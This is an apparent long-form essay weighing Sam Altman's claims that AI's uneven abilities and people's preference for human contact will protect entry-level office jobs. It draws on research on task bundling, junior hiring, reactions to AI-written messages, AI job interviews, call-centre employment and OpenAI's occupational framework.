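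In *The task is not the job*, Garicano uses travel agents as an example. Software could search flights and issue tickets without an agent, and travel agent employment is now more than 60% below its dot-com peak. The agents who remain tend to plan expensive, complicated trips, where software is weaker, and they have benefited from this. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025.

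A job is harder to split between AI and people when nobody can predict which tasks a customer will need. Garicano reports that a Chinese customer service company has used its own specialised AI for two years but still needs human agents, because a routine call can turn into a delicate one. A manager there said that constantly switching between AI and people would cost too much. This is a counterexample to Altman's 2025 claim that customer support would be "totally, totally gone", though it is only one firm.

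Tasks also stay together in one job when doing one helps with another, as when a radiologist reads a scan better after talking to the patient, or when splitting them would leave nobody able to tell whose mistake ruined the result. Garicano thinks that these ties will save many of the office jobs that Amodei expects to disappear. But better software could weaken them. According to Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), a summary of a talk he gave in July, he considers unbundling, or splitting jobs into separate tasks, the real threat to workers, because little of their jobs would remain if coordination became easy enough.

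### Why beginners may lose most

Kremer's model gives a reason to prefer experienced people for the remaining work. When workers do tasks one after another, the most skilled should take the last stages, because a mistake there destroys all the earlier work. Rembrandt's assistants, for example, prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and he painted the face and hands. Reviewing a report that AI has finished is also a last stage, and a 22-year-old in her first month on the job usually isn't ready for it.

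In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) studied what happened to American occupations when computers took over some of their tasks between 1980 and 2018. They assume that everyone in an occupation must be able to do all the tasks that remain. Automating the easy tasks therefore raises the standard for entry, so fewer people qualify and pay rises. Automating the hard tasks lowers the standard, so more people can do the job and pay falls.

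The tasks accounting clerks lost were mostly simple bookkeeping. Their numbers fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while typical hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Inventory clerks lost some of their harder tasks, such as working out prices. Their numbers rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and typical pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. Autor and Thompson find the same pattern across 303 occupations. They acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may also have fallen because firms didn't need more of what the clerks produced.

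AI could therefore help beginners in jobs whose difficult part it does well. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs* reports Autor's example of taxi drivers, whose numbers rose 249% between 2000 and 2020, when services such as Uber made it easier to start driving. A first-year bank analyst is in a worse position, because AI is better at the drafting and summarising she does now than at the judgement she would have learned later.

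Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, looked for this in the records of 65 million American workers and in job advertisements. They counted a firm as an AI adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. After 2023, tasks that AI can do became less common in these firms' advertisements for junior jobs, but not for senior ones. Senior tasks didn't noticeably move into junior jobs to replace them. Within six quarters, junior employment at the adopters had fallen about 9% relative to other firms, mostly through slower hiring, while senior employment continued on its earlier path.

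The decline began in early 2023, which seems too soon for AI to have already been doing those jobs. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms may have stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over later. If those firms underestimated how jagged AI would be, as Altman says he did, some of the lost hiring could come back.

German managers seem to distinguish between simple and complex junior work. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) surveyed managers at 1,435 firms and asked them to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity. Some read about standardised tasks and others about complex tasks that required judgement and knowledge of the context. Managers who read about complex tasks were 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a beginner. They also considered human oversight more important, but only by 0.15 points.

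The managers expected AI to reduce their hiring of experienced staff over the next two years, though by less than their hiring of beginners. Rost and Stephany had predicted instead that AI would increase demand for experienced people. The managers' answers describe intentions rather than decisions, but they fit the headcount formula, since a firm may value supervisors more and still need fewer of them.

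Juniors may not be protected even when a job can't easily be split. In Gans (2026), *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, a senior worker may take charge of the machine that does a junior's old task, because running it requires knowledge of the whole case. Bundling these tasks then protects the senior job but eliminates the junior one.

Firms that stop hiring juniors may eventually run short of people who can supervise AI. Gan argues that people learn to judge work by doing it and making mistakes, so the supply of evaluators falls only when the missing beginners would have become senior. If analysts take ten years to become senior, a bank that stopped recruiting them in 2023 wouldn't notice the shortage until about 2033. Nobody has been able to test this yet. Gan separately tested for an early effect on young people's employment and found none, but couldn't observe hiring directly.

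## What does Altman's trial of AI replies to email and Slack show?

Altman's second reason, the human part of work, doesn't depend on AI making mistakes. In Sydney, he supported it by describing how he had let an AI answer his email and Slack messages and disliked the result. Six days later, he told CNBC that people like dealing with other people, but he didn't mention the trial.

### What he did

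In the fullest quotation, from Morrissey, Altman said he "briefly tried to let AI do my messaging", meaning his emails, text messages and Slack. He offered this as the strongest example of a threshold beyond which he didn't want to use AI. According to the Reuters text in TechCentral, he had the AI reply with the words "This is Sam's AI". He then went back to answering some messages himself, though the AI may have kept answering the rest. He said messaging took up "a huge amount of my time", but he couldn't imagine outsourcing it "anytime soon".

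None of the published accounts includes the length of the trial, the model Altman used, the number of messages, a sample reply or the recipients' reactions.

Altman had talked about his messages four weeks earlier, at a conference held by the payments company Stripe. In the transcript, Stripe's *A conversation with Sam Altman*, he says he writes to a few hundred OpenAI employees a day, usually one or two quick messages each, "not done by an agent". Even at 30 seconds a person, writing to 300 people would take two and a half hours. But he also says he had felt he was drowning in messages and had built himself an AI messaging app, which worked and which he trusted. He doesn't say whether the app wrote replies or only sorted incoming messages.

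That spring he also described letting an AI agent act on his computer. He had been certain he would always make it ask permission at each step, but after a few hours he let it act without asking. *Sam Altman watched 900 million people talk to one personality every week*, a summary of the interview in the newsletter The AI Corner, says the agent handled email and messages, and that he liked this so much he stopped wanting to close his laptop.

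These accounts may describe one trial or several. They are consistent if Altman is happy for software to sort his messages and answer the dull ones, but not to write to his colleagues for him. In that case, he kept for himself only the part of answering messages that he thought was personal.

### Why did he stop?

Altman could have stopped because the replies were poor, because the people he writes to wanted to hear from him, or because he disliked the experience. Poor replies would only be another example of jagged capability, and a better model could fix them. The other two reasons involve a preference for having a person write the replies.

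TechRadar's *'I'm delighted to be wrong about this'* states that the quality of the replies had little to do with it, but quotes nothing from Altman to support this. His praise for his messaging app in April is better evidence that the software was good enough, if the same software wrote the replies. But he said in August that he felt limited by how little useful context AI had about him. An AI that didn't know his history with each colleague could have written replies that were fluent but wrong for the person receiving them.

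Altman's comment that "we really do care about our interactions with people" doesn't show whether anyone complained. The best evidence of how recipients react is an August 2026 post by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, which Willison (2026) reproduces. Brockman wrote that many people at OpenAI connect their ChatGPT to Slack, and that colleagues really dislike it when someone else's ChatGPT asks them for help with a task, though they would happily do the same work if the coworker asked. Employees of an AI company should be more tolerant of this than most people, so their reaction suggests that others would dislike it too, but Brockman gave no numbers.

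Colleagues may want human contact, but they may also be objecting to the prospect of endless requests, or to doing a favour for someone who couldn't be bothered to ask. Asking a favour normally takes a little time and causes some embarrassment, which discourages frivolous requests. An agent can ask fifty people with no effort or embarrassment for its owner.

Altman's discomfort is the best documented of the three reasons, since "surprisingly dehumanising to watch" describes his reaction to watching. He could have felt that way even if every recipient had been satisfied.

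Altman also had a practical reason to keep writing the messages himself. He told Stripe's audience that the context he picked up from those hundreds of short exchanges was sometimes very helpful. An executive who delegates the messages could lose that context. This reason for keeping a person involved doesn't depend on anyone preferring a human, and it would weaken if an AI could tell him what he had missed.

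Habit may also have played a part. On the Founders podcast in August, Altman said he still scrolled through his inbox looking for the least painful email to answer first, although he had a faster way. The AI Corner quotes him as saying, "By revealed preference, I have a better way to do it now". Economists use "revealed preference" to mean what people want, judged by what they do. By that standard Altman prefers doing his email by hand, yet he says he doesn't like it. His return to answering messages himself is therefore weak evidence that he values doing so, and the argument depends mostly on his stated discomfort.

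### The text and the label

Readers of a message labeled as coming from "Sam's AI" may dislike the writing, or they may dislike knowing that AI wrote it. Researchers can separate these reactions by showing people the same text under different labels.

Choudhury, Vanneste and Zohrehvand (2024), in *The Wade Test*, studied a case close to Altman's. In a field experiment at one firm, employees tried to tell their chief executive's answers from those of an AI built to imitate that executive. They were right 59% of the time, somewhat better than chance. They rated answers they believed came from the AI as less helpful, regardless of who had written them.

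That result alone doesn't show that the belief lowered the rating, since employees might have guessed that AI wrote an answer because they found it unhelpful. Choudhury and colleagues therefore ran a second study with a general audience, using public statements by chief executives and AI imitations of them. They supplied the labels, which didn't always match the real author. People rated answers labeled as AI less helpful whether a person or an AI had written them, so the label itself had an effect.

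As far as the accounts show, Altman tried only AI replies that recipients knew were written by AI. He couldn't have learned from this whether they would have minded the same replies if they had believed he wrote them. A full comparison would need both human and AI text, each labeled sometimes as human and sometimes as AI.

Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman, who research business communication, found a similar effect in ordinary office email. Coman's employer, Warrington College of Business, describes an earlier study in which the pair had ChatGPT and Google's Help Me Write each draft a correction, a congratulation and an apology. Professionals liked all six messages when they didn't know AI was involved. When they learned that it was, they found all three ChatGPT messages and one of the Google messages less sincere and caring.

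In a larger 2025 study, Cardon and Coman showed 1,100 professionals emails from managers, with the parts that AI had written or edited highlighted, according to USC Marshall. University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?* reports that AI made the emails look more professional, but managers who used a medium or high level of assistance for routine messages risked losing their employees' trust. Some participants also questioned the managers' competence, PsyPost reports, because they expected a manager to be able to write a simple email unaided. Participants judged their own use of AI more kindly than their boss's.

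Besides passing on information, a message can show that the sender spent time on the reader. This matters a lot in an apology and hardly at all in a note confirming a meeting time. Better writing can't show that the sender spent that time, so this part of the penalty for AI might remain however much the models improve.

But readers may also treat the label as a warning about quality. People who have read a lot of padded AI text may expect more of it and mark down the next message before reading it properly. Matt Comyn, Altman's host in Sydney, has complained that corporate AI produces "work slop". If that expectation explains the lower ratings, they should recover as AI-written messages get better. The lower scores for helpfulness in the chief executive study fit this explanation, while the lower scores for sincerity in Cardon and Coman's work fit the first explanation better. Cardon and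 Coman also found that professionals who use AI often tend to view AI-assisted writing more favourably. They could be getting used to it, although people who already liked AI writing may use it more.

Outside an experiment, readers aren't shown which sentences AI wrote. WICPA's *Workplace survey* (2026) describes a test in which the careers site Resume Now showed 1,006 American workers two workplace messages and asked which one AI had written. The human-written message was the choice of 48%, about what random guessing would produce, and 74% of those who were wrong felt confident. The test used a single pair of messages, so the exact figure means little. Still, people who can't recognise AI writing will penalise it only when someone tells them AI was used or when they guess that it was, sometimes wrongly.

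Altman therefore chose the honest version of the trial by announcing that AI was writing his replies, but this was also the version most likely to feel cold. A firm that wants to save money on correspondence can use AI without telling anyone. It would risk its employees' or customers' trust if they found out, but until then their preference for a person wouldn't stop the firm.

These studies also measure opinions of a message or its sender. The professionals in Cardon and Coman's study thought less of a manager who relied on AI, but they didn't have to decide whether to pay someone a salary to write the emails instead.

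### Benbot and other stand-ins

Ben Chan of Quantium, a data analytics company, also spoke at the Sydney conference and had reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Altman. He presented "Benbot", a digital twin of himself built with Anthropic's Claude. According to CommBank (2026), Benbot contains a codified version of his writing style and his beliefs about leadership. It gives his team the kind of feedback he would give, so they can revise their work without waiting for him. Sam Hemphill, a CommBank executive, had also made a twin, and liked that it kept things moving "without me being the bottleneck". Chan then showed the audience the two twins interacting.

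Chan's staff may well see Benbot differently from the way Altman's colleagues saw his AI. Someone who writes to Altman and gets his AI loses a reply from Altman, while someone who shows Benbot a rough draft gets an extra round of comments and can presumably still ask Chan. People may accept an imitation of a busy person when it adds to their access but resent it when it reduces that access. The bank's account contains only the executives' opinions, so it doesn't show whether this is true.

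OpenAI offers software that can take over a user's messages. The AI Corner reports that the agent that handled Altman's email that spring ran in the company's Codex app. Altman also told Stripe's audience that people would be surprised by how much of their drudgery they could leave to AI, including "responding to very boring things". His company is promoting something close to what he gave up, though perhaps for different messages, since many people would gladly automate a complaint to an airline but never a birthday message.

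Altman doesn't expect agents to keep using people's inboxes. According to Commonwealth Bank, he told Comyn that companies currently make agents use channels designed for humans, and that he expected agents to reach the same services and data "via a different channel". He had described something similar to the economist Tyler Cowen in October 2025, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. There he imagined his agent and another person's agent settling most things between them and involving their owners only when necessary. He said OpenAI was "very far" from having this internally, but suspected that was because nobody there had tried.

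If agents get their own channel, many messages could disappear without anybody having to read one from an AI. For example, a first-year bank analyst may have to chase a colleague for figures, and the colleague might resent a request from her ChatGPT, as Brockman's staff do. If her agent can get the figures directly from the colleague's agent, she doesn't have to chase anyone and the colleague isn't annoyed. People's dislike of AI messages would still protect the conversations they want to have, but a lot of junior work consists of conversations both sides would happily avoid.

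### From one inbox to entry-level jobs

Altman generalized far beyond his own experience when he drew a conclusion about jobs from the trial. A preference for hearing from a person would protect entry-level office jobs only if people cared about hearing from junior employees about as much as they care about hearing from him, and if employers were willing to pay for it.

A chief executive's attention is unusually scarce. When Altman sends an OpenAI employee a two-line reply, she learns that he read her message and thought it worth answering. If his AI wrote the same reply, she would learn almost nothing about what he thinks. The sender's personal attention matters much less when a first-year analyst emails the latest version of a spreadsheet, because most recipients only want the spreadsheet to be right.

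Much junior work also reaches people who don't know who did it. The analyst drafts a memo, her manager edits it, and it goes to the client under the manager's name. A client who insists on dealing with a person is thinking of the manager, so this preference protects the manager. If the manager starts from an AI draft instead, the client still has the same person to call, and the bank may need one fewer analyst.

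Altman was also free to choose because he runs the company. If he finds automated replies dehumanising, he can spend hours a day writing his own. A junior employee who feels the same way about her work can't make that decision for her employer. Comyn's bank announced 120 job cuts in the month of the conference and explicitly attributed them to productivity gains from AI, according to The Next Web's *Australia’s biggest bank says corporate AI is racking up bigger bills*. It had announced 90 cuts earlier in the year. These are small numbers for Australia's biggest bank, and companies sometimes blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. But the cuts show that a firm can host a conversation about the value of human contact while it reduces its staff.

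No job depended on the trial's outcome. If the AI had handled every message perfectly, Altman would still have been OpenAI's chief executive, with more free time. The person most likely to lose work would have been an assistant who helped with his correspondence. Altman kept doing a task himself because he wanted to, which is different from an employer keeping an employee because customers or colleagues insist.

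Brockman's observation is more useful here than Altman's story because it concerns ordinary coworkers. If people will do favours for a colleague but not for her software, a junior employee who knows whom to ask can get things done that an agent can't. That gives a firm some reason to employ her, at least while getting the figures still requires asking someone for them.

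## Where do people insist on dealing with a person?

On CNBC, Altman extended his claim beyond his own inbox to customers, colleagues and the audience for creative work. He had been blunter in Sydney, where he said, "We care about people. We don't care about machines that much", according to Willing (2026) in *Sam Altman Softens Stance on AI Replacing Jobs*.

People can show that they prefer dealing with a person by saying so in a survey, choosing a person over a machine, or paying more for a person. A bank customer might tell a pollster that she wants to speak to a human, but use the chatbot because the phone queue is forty minutes long, and refuse to pay an extra dollar a month for a bank with more staff. Willingness to pay matters most for jobs, because somebody has to cover the salary. Researchers have found a clear preference for people in emotional conversations, but much less evidence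 of it when someone mainly wants to get something done.

### Sympathy from a person or a machine

The best evidence for Altman comes from *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025). In nine studies, 6,282 participants described their own emotional situations and received replies written by an AI. The researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants rated the supposedly human replies as more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. Those who suspected that the "human" had used AI gave lower ratings.

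In Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, participants rated replies that mainly showed the writer understood the feeling almost the same whether they were labeled as human or AI. The label made a difference when replies expressed concern or claimed to share the feeling.

Participants also acted on this preference when they could have an AI reply immediately or a human one later. Many chose to wait, and some waited just to have a person read their story without answering it. The Jerusalem Post's *Study* reports that people were willing to wait days. Participants who chose the AI reply mostly wanted speed or were curious.

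Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, studied online text conversations with 492 people. The AI created more closeness than human partners did in emotional exchanges, but only when participants believed it was human.

Jagged capability can't explain these results, because the AI's words were good enough when people thought a person had written them, so a better model wouldn't close the gap. But the label hardly mattered for the kind of reply that much of office work needs. A customer who disputes a charge wants someone to understand what happened and reverse the charge, and she may not care whether anyone shares her annoyance.

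### Applicants who chose the AI interviewer

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) tested whether job applicants want to be interviewed by a human. They worked with a recruitment company on an experiment covering 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned eligible applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent that identified itself as AI, or a choice between the two. Applicants knew that human recruiters would make every hiring decision.

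Of the about 13,000 applicants who chose between an AI interviewer and a human one, 78% chose the AI. The share was 69% among those who applied in person and 82% among those who applied remotely. Even among surveyed applicants who thought AI would affect them badly at work, 65% chose the AI interviewer, compared with 77% of those who expected it to help them.

Jabarian and Henkel think convenience was probably a major reason, since the AI could interview people whenever they liked, including straight after the invitation. Applicants may therefore have chosen the AI to get an interview sooner, rather than because they preferred a machine to a person. Firms that use AI for customer contact will usually offer the same choice between software now and a person later, though, because software is available at any hour and customers don't have to queue for it.

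Applicants assigned to the AI interviewer found the conversation less natural but were about as willing to recommend the company to a friend. They were also more likely to get a job offer: 9.73% did, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a human interviewer. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel report that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

In 5% of the AI interviews, the applicant ended the conversation because they didn't want to talk to an AI. The figure might be higher among customers, who can take their business elsewhere, while an applicant who hangs up may miss out on a job. Applicants who chose a human interviewer had somewhat better test scores, so employers competing for strong candidates may have more reason to offer one.

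*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, cautions that the experiment covers one provider, one labour market and one kind of job. Jabarian also became an unpaid adviser to the recruitment company after the study ended. Still, the experiment was large and involved real jobs, and its division of work fits Altman's explanation poorly. The AI took over the conversation, a task he expects people to keep, while humans read the results and decided.

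### What buyers paid

In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) used real money to test whether people value human-made products. Each of 296 people designed three simple computer games by giving an AI coding agent three rounds of instructions, then acted as a customer. Another AI model designed games by itself, in a single attempt and without being able to test the result. In later studies, 180 people with creative jobs designed games and 549 others only bought them.

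Each buyer stated the most she would pay, up to a dollar, to play a new game instead of the plain version it came from. The computer then drew a random price. If the price was below her maximum, she paid that price and played the new game. Because her answer didn't affect the price, she had no reason to understate the game's value.

In the first study, buyers would pay 47 cents on average for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human designers' games. The creative professionals' games also did worse than the AI's, by a smaller margin. That result concerns quality. To find out whether buyers also cared who the designer was, Conlon and Schwardmann told only some of them and compared the AI's lead in the two groups:

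value of the human label = AI's lead when buyers didn't know − AI's lead when they did

Across all the studies, the difference was 0.8 cents (6.8 − 6.0), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Buyers remembered the labels correctly for 93% of the games, so they hadn't overlooked them. Buyers without labels couldn't tell which games were which. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer made no difference either.

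This is bad news for a firm that hopes to charge more by labeling an ordinary product "designed by a human". It is weaker evidence about Altman's example of creators, because people may follow a singer for years, while these buyers played for about a minute and knew nothing about the designers. An AI had also written the code for the "human" games. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that buyers might value a designer they knew, and that the results may not extend to markets with stars, such as music and books.

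People may also pay more for a human-made object if it is unique. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas describes an experiment he ran with Graelin Mandel in which people bid for art prints. A human-made print gained 44% in value when it was the only copy instead of one of many, while an AI-generated print gained 21%. These percentages compare each kind of print with itself, so they don't show that bidders paid more for human work in general. Bidders may not fully believe that an AI picture is unique, since the machine could always make another. This effect helps artists more than people who write routine documents such as quarterly reports.

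The game designers liked the human part of the work. About 81% were at least moderately proud of their games, and 87.5% at least moderately enjoyed making them. Altman could be right about what people want from their jobs even if customers won't pay for it.

### Call centres

Customer service is the obvious place to look for a preference for human contact in the real economy, because callers often ask for a person and it was the one occupation Altman had named as "totally, totally gone".

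Call-centre employment has shrunk, but not by much. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) puts it 5.3% below its December 2023 peak worldwide. Employment has been lower than a year earlier in each of the last eight quarters, after no such falls between 2009, when the data began, and then. The latest fall was the steepest. In middle-income countries, call centres grew in line with other office work until ChatGPT came out and have fallen behind it since, which a general slump in office hiring would not explain.

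American figures are similar. Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine, cites official counts of 2,859,000 customer service representatives in 2023 and 2,753,000 now, a fall of just under 4%. Its contributors suspect the true decline is closer to 10%.

The Philippines, the largest centre for outsourced phone work, is still adding jobs. *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the country's outsourcing industry had about 1.9 million workers at the end of 2025 and expected 1.96 million a year later. But the industry has cut its target for 2028 from 2.5 million to between 1.85 million and 2.14 million, and the low end of that range is below the 2025 level. Sellers also cites a forecast by the research firm Cavell that the number of human agents worldwide will rise from 15.3 million in 2025 to 16.8 million in 2029, though Revelio's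 count of actual jobs is already falling.

Firms still want a lot of human call-centre agents. Contact Center Pipeline estimates that 30% to 45% of American agents leave each year and that employers must fill more than 750,000 jobs annually to replace them. A company could therefore shrink its call centre quickly without dismissing anyone, but most have evidently kept recruiting.

They may have done so for reasons other than their customers' feelings. The software may not be good enough, which is roughly what Benjamin Shestakofsky, a sociologist at Cornell, suggested to Fortune (2026). People may also be cheaper. Sellers reports a prediction by the consultancy Gartner that using generative AI to resolve a customer's problem will cost more than $3 by 2030, more than many offshore human agents cost today.

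Even a real preference doesn't guarantee anyone a job. Customers rarely pay by the call, so a firm feels their preference mainly when they leave. It should keep people on the phones if

L × V > C_person − C_AI

where L is the share of callers who leave because they got an AI, V is what a customer is worth to the firm, and the right-hand side is the extra cost of having a person take the call. Suppose a call costs $8 with a person and $2 with AI, and a customer is worth $150. If 3% of callers leave, the firm loses $4.50 a call and saves $6, so it automates. If 5% leave, it loses $7.50 and keeps its agents. A survey in which 80% of customers say they prefer a human doesn't tell the firm which case it is in.

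### Two companies that changed their minds

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank, Altman's host in Sydney, announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union took the matter to Australia's workplace tribunal. The union said calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. In August the bank apologised and reversed the cuts, saying it had not properly considered everything relevant and that the jobs were not redundant.

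On this account, the bank misjudged how much work was left for people. The case provides little evidence about whether callers would have rejected a bot that solved their problems. The bank did not give up on replacing staff, since it attributed further job cuts to AI in 2026.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is a more mixed case. In February 2024 it said that an assistant built with OpenAI's technology had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting human agents again so that customers could always reach a person, but it kept the assistant.

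Lower quality is a performance problem that a better model might fix. The promise that a person will always be available sounds more like a response to customers' preference for people, though they may want that promise only because the AI sometimes fails them. A customer who asks for a human after the bot has misunderstood her three times looks the same in the company's records as one who would never have talked to it.

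Companies could fairly easily tell whether customers prefer a person or are reacting to a bot that performs poorly. They could measure the share of callers who ask for a person before the bot has had a chance to help, and see whether it falls as the bot improves. Neither Klarna nor Commonwealth Bank has published such a figure, so I'd attribute the bank's reversal to poor planning and Klarna's mostly to the bot's poor performance, with some customer preference for a person.

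### OpenAI's own list of jobs that need a person

Altman presented the human part of work in Sydney as something he had learned from experience, but OpenAI had published a version of the argument a month earlier. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition*, dated 25 April 2026, says that an occupation may survive "because customers want human interaction", among other reasons. It summarises a method for sorting American occupations by whether AI can do a meaningful share of the tasks, whether a person is still central to delivering, supervising or taking responsibility for the work, and whether demand will grow enough to absorb the productivity gain if AI makes the service cheaper.

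The full report is Richmond (2026), in *The AI jobs transition framework*. To answer the question about people, Richmond had GPT-5.4, one of OpenAI's models, classify each occupation. A person could be necessary for any of these reasons:

- The law requires a licensed person, or somebody has to answer for the result. Court reporters rank near the top in AI exposure, for example, but most American jurisdictions still require a human to certify the transcript.
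- The value of the service depends on trust, care, persuasion, teaching or human connection.
- The work requires physical action, as nursing and plumbing do.

The answers to the three questions put each occupation into one of four groups.

| Group | Share of US jobs | Typical reason | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | 18% | AI can do much of the work, and no person is strictly necessary | Data-entry clerks, telemarketers |
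| Will reorganise | 24% | A person is necessary, but demand won't grow enough to keep everyone | Lawyers, accountants, teachers |
| Could grow with AI | 12% | Lower costs bring in many new customers | Tutors, personal financial advisers |
| Less immediate change | 46% | AI can do little of the central work so far | Electricians, roofers |

Richmond says these shares are a guide to where pressure may appear first, not a forecast of job losses. OpenAI has since applied the method to the European Union and found a smaller share of jobs in the riskiest group than in the United States.

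The framework supports Altman less than its date suggests. Richmond's strict definition of necessity excludes a general preference for talking to people. In her example of customer service, AI may already be able to do almost all of a virtual agent's tasks, but many people would still rather speak to a human. OpenAI's calculation therefore doesn't treat any job as protected by the preference Altman described to CNBC, for talking to somebody at the company. Counting that preference might move some occupations out of the riskiest group.

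The jobs that will "reorganise" are a further problem for Altman. OpenAI is most confident about these jobs that AI can do a lot and a person must stay, yet it says employment in them may fall because each lawyer or accountant will get through more work.

It is also odd to ask a language model where people are indispensable. GPT-5.4 can draw on what people have written about lawyers and teachers, but it can't observe how many clients would leave if their lawyer were a machine. The estimates of demand come from OpenAI's models too. Richmond compared the groups using real data, with mixed results. ChatGPT users apply it to 24% of task time in the riskiest jobs, against 6% in the least affected ones. But between early 2024 and early 2026, unemployment rose by 0.6 percentage points in the group where OpenAI expects the least change and by 0.3 points in each of the others.

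### Will richer customers pay for people?

Customers who won't pay for a person today might if AI makes them richer. Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, uses this idea to argue that human work could survive even if machines could make everything people now make.

Imas reasons from the history of farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today. Machines made food cheap, people could eat only so much of it, and they spent the money they saved on other things. Imas expects AI to make anything a machine can produce cheap too, and spending to shift to what he calls the relational sector, where the person is part of what the customer is buying. He counts teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare and hospitality as part of this sector, along with art and craft.

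Suppose a household spends $70 of every $100 on goods that AI can make and $30 on services it values because a person provides them. AI then halves the price of the goods. The same goods now cost the household $35, which leaves it another $35 to spend. If it spends $10 of that on more goods and $25 on services, services rise from 30% to 55% of its spending.

The shift depends on income elasticity, the percentage by which demand for something rises when income rises by 1%. When it is above 1, people spend a growing share of their income on that thing as they get richer. Imas cites research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute more than 75% of past shifts between sectors to rising incomes and the rest to changes in relative prices. He also notes that the richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, and much more than that ratio on restaurant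 meals, entertainment and education.

Imas accepts that workers' share of total income may fall, and he thinks his argument works best for rich countries. It may not hold for the Philippines, whose call centres sell cheap labour to foreign companies.

Altman's example from business is Starbucks, which automated more of its work, decided this had been a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per shop. Its chief executive credited handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats, so some of the appeal to customers may come from the seating rather than the baristas.

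Philip Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, debated Imas on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in June 2026. He doubts that the habits of today's rich are a good guide to future spending. People have become vastly richer since the Middle Ages, when the wealthy kept musicians, yet they spend almost none of their income on live performers. Inventors gave them other things to buy, and AI could speed up the supply of new things. Imas answers that performers are too narrow an example, and that care and education already make up a large part of the economy. He seems right about their size, but parents pay a school partly because children need to learn. If a machine could teach equally well, it's hard to say how much parents would still pay for a teacher's company.

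Tastes can also change without anyone getting richer. Richmond writes that the need for human connection at work is "largely based on what people prefer today". The job applicants who thought well of AI were more likely to choose it. More people may come to think well of it as they use it, though a bad experience could lower their opinion.

Even if Imas is right, most of the jobs he describes aren't entry-level office jobs. A graduate who would once have become an analyst might train as a teacher or therapist instead. That would help total employment, but it wouldn't make Altman right about office work. Inside a bank, a preference for people could protect a trainee adviser who discusses mortgages with customers in person, but it does little for a junior analyst who never meets them.

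## Could slow adoption or growing demand explain the gap better?

A bank might keep its junior analysts even if AI could do their work and no client cared who did it. The bank may not have changed how it works yet, or cheaper analysis may have brought in enough new business to keep everyone busy. Altman himself has suggested that firms are slow to change.

### "So much inertia"

In August 2026, the podcaster David Senra asked Altman about a prediction by Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce software company Shopify, that 2026 would be the year every business was up for grabs. Altman disagreed. He had expected disruption soon after GPT-4 came out in 2023, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment*, but "the economy just has so much inertia" that people kept buying from the same companies. He recalled that customers still visited Blockbuster,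 a video rental chain, after Netflix started sending DVDs by post. He was grateful for the delay because he thought it would make the transition "smoother and slower", but it meant that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines".

The longer quotation in Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI* shows that Altman was mostly thinking of software companies losing customers to new rivals, which is different from junior employees losing their jobs. A company with loyal customers can still cut its staff, though it is under less pressure to.

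When Altman rejected Amodei's forecast in June 2025, he talked about "the inertia of society," so he had already allowed for some delay. He now thought he hadn't allowed for enough. He also told Commonwealth Bank's audience in Sydney that "no one has a playbook" for rolling out AI tools quickly across a company while keeping people productive and secure.

Slow adoption protects junior employees less than the reasons Altman gave CNBC. An analyst who still has her job only because her bank is slow to adopt AI could lose it even if AI never improved again, because the bank would in time catch up with what the models can already do, just as Blockbuster's customers eventually left.

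Slow adoption may also be a result of jagged capability. Jez Corden of Windows Central suspects that many businesses hold back because the tools make too many mistakes to be useful. In a survey, a firm that tried AI on its invoices and gave up looks the same as one that never tried. The speed at which large companies adopted coding tools supports his view, because the models worked well for coding and the companies' managers were presumably as resistant to change as anyone.

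Altman partly blamed the products. He said AI had all the technological pieces but had not yet had its "iPhone moment", and called this "mostly a product failure". If he is right, a better product could end the delay suddenly.

### How many firms use AI?

Estimates of AI use vary widely. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* tabulates the national results, and Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026) breaks them down by firm size. Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) reports a survey of individuals. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia with the help of central banks. Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) gives a figure from Ramp, which processes business payments and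 can see which of its customers pay for AI.

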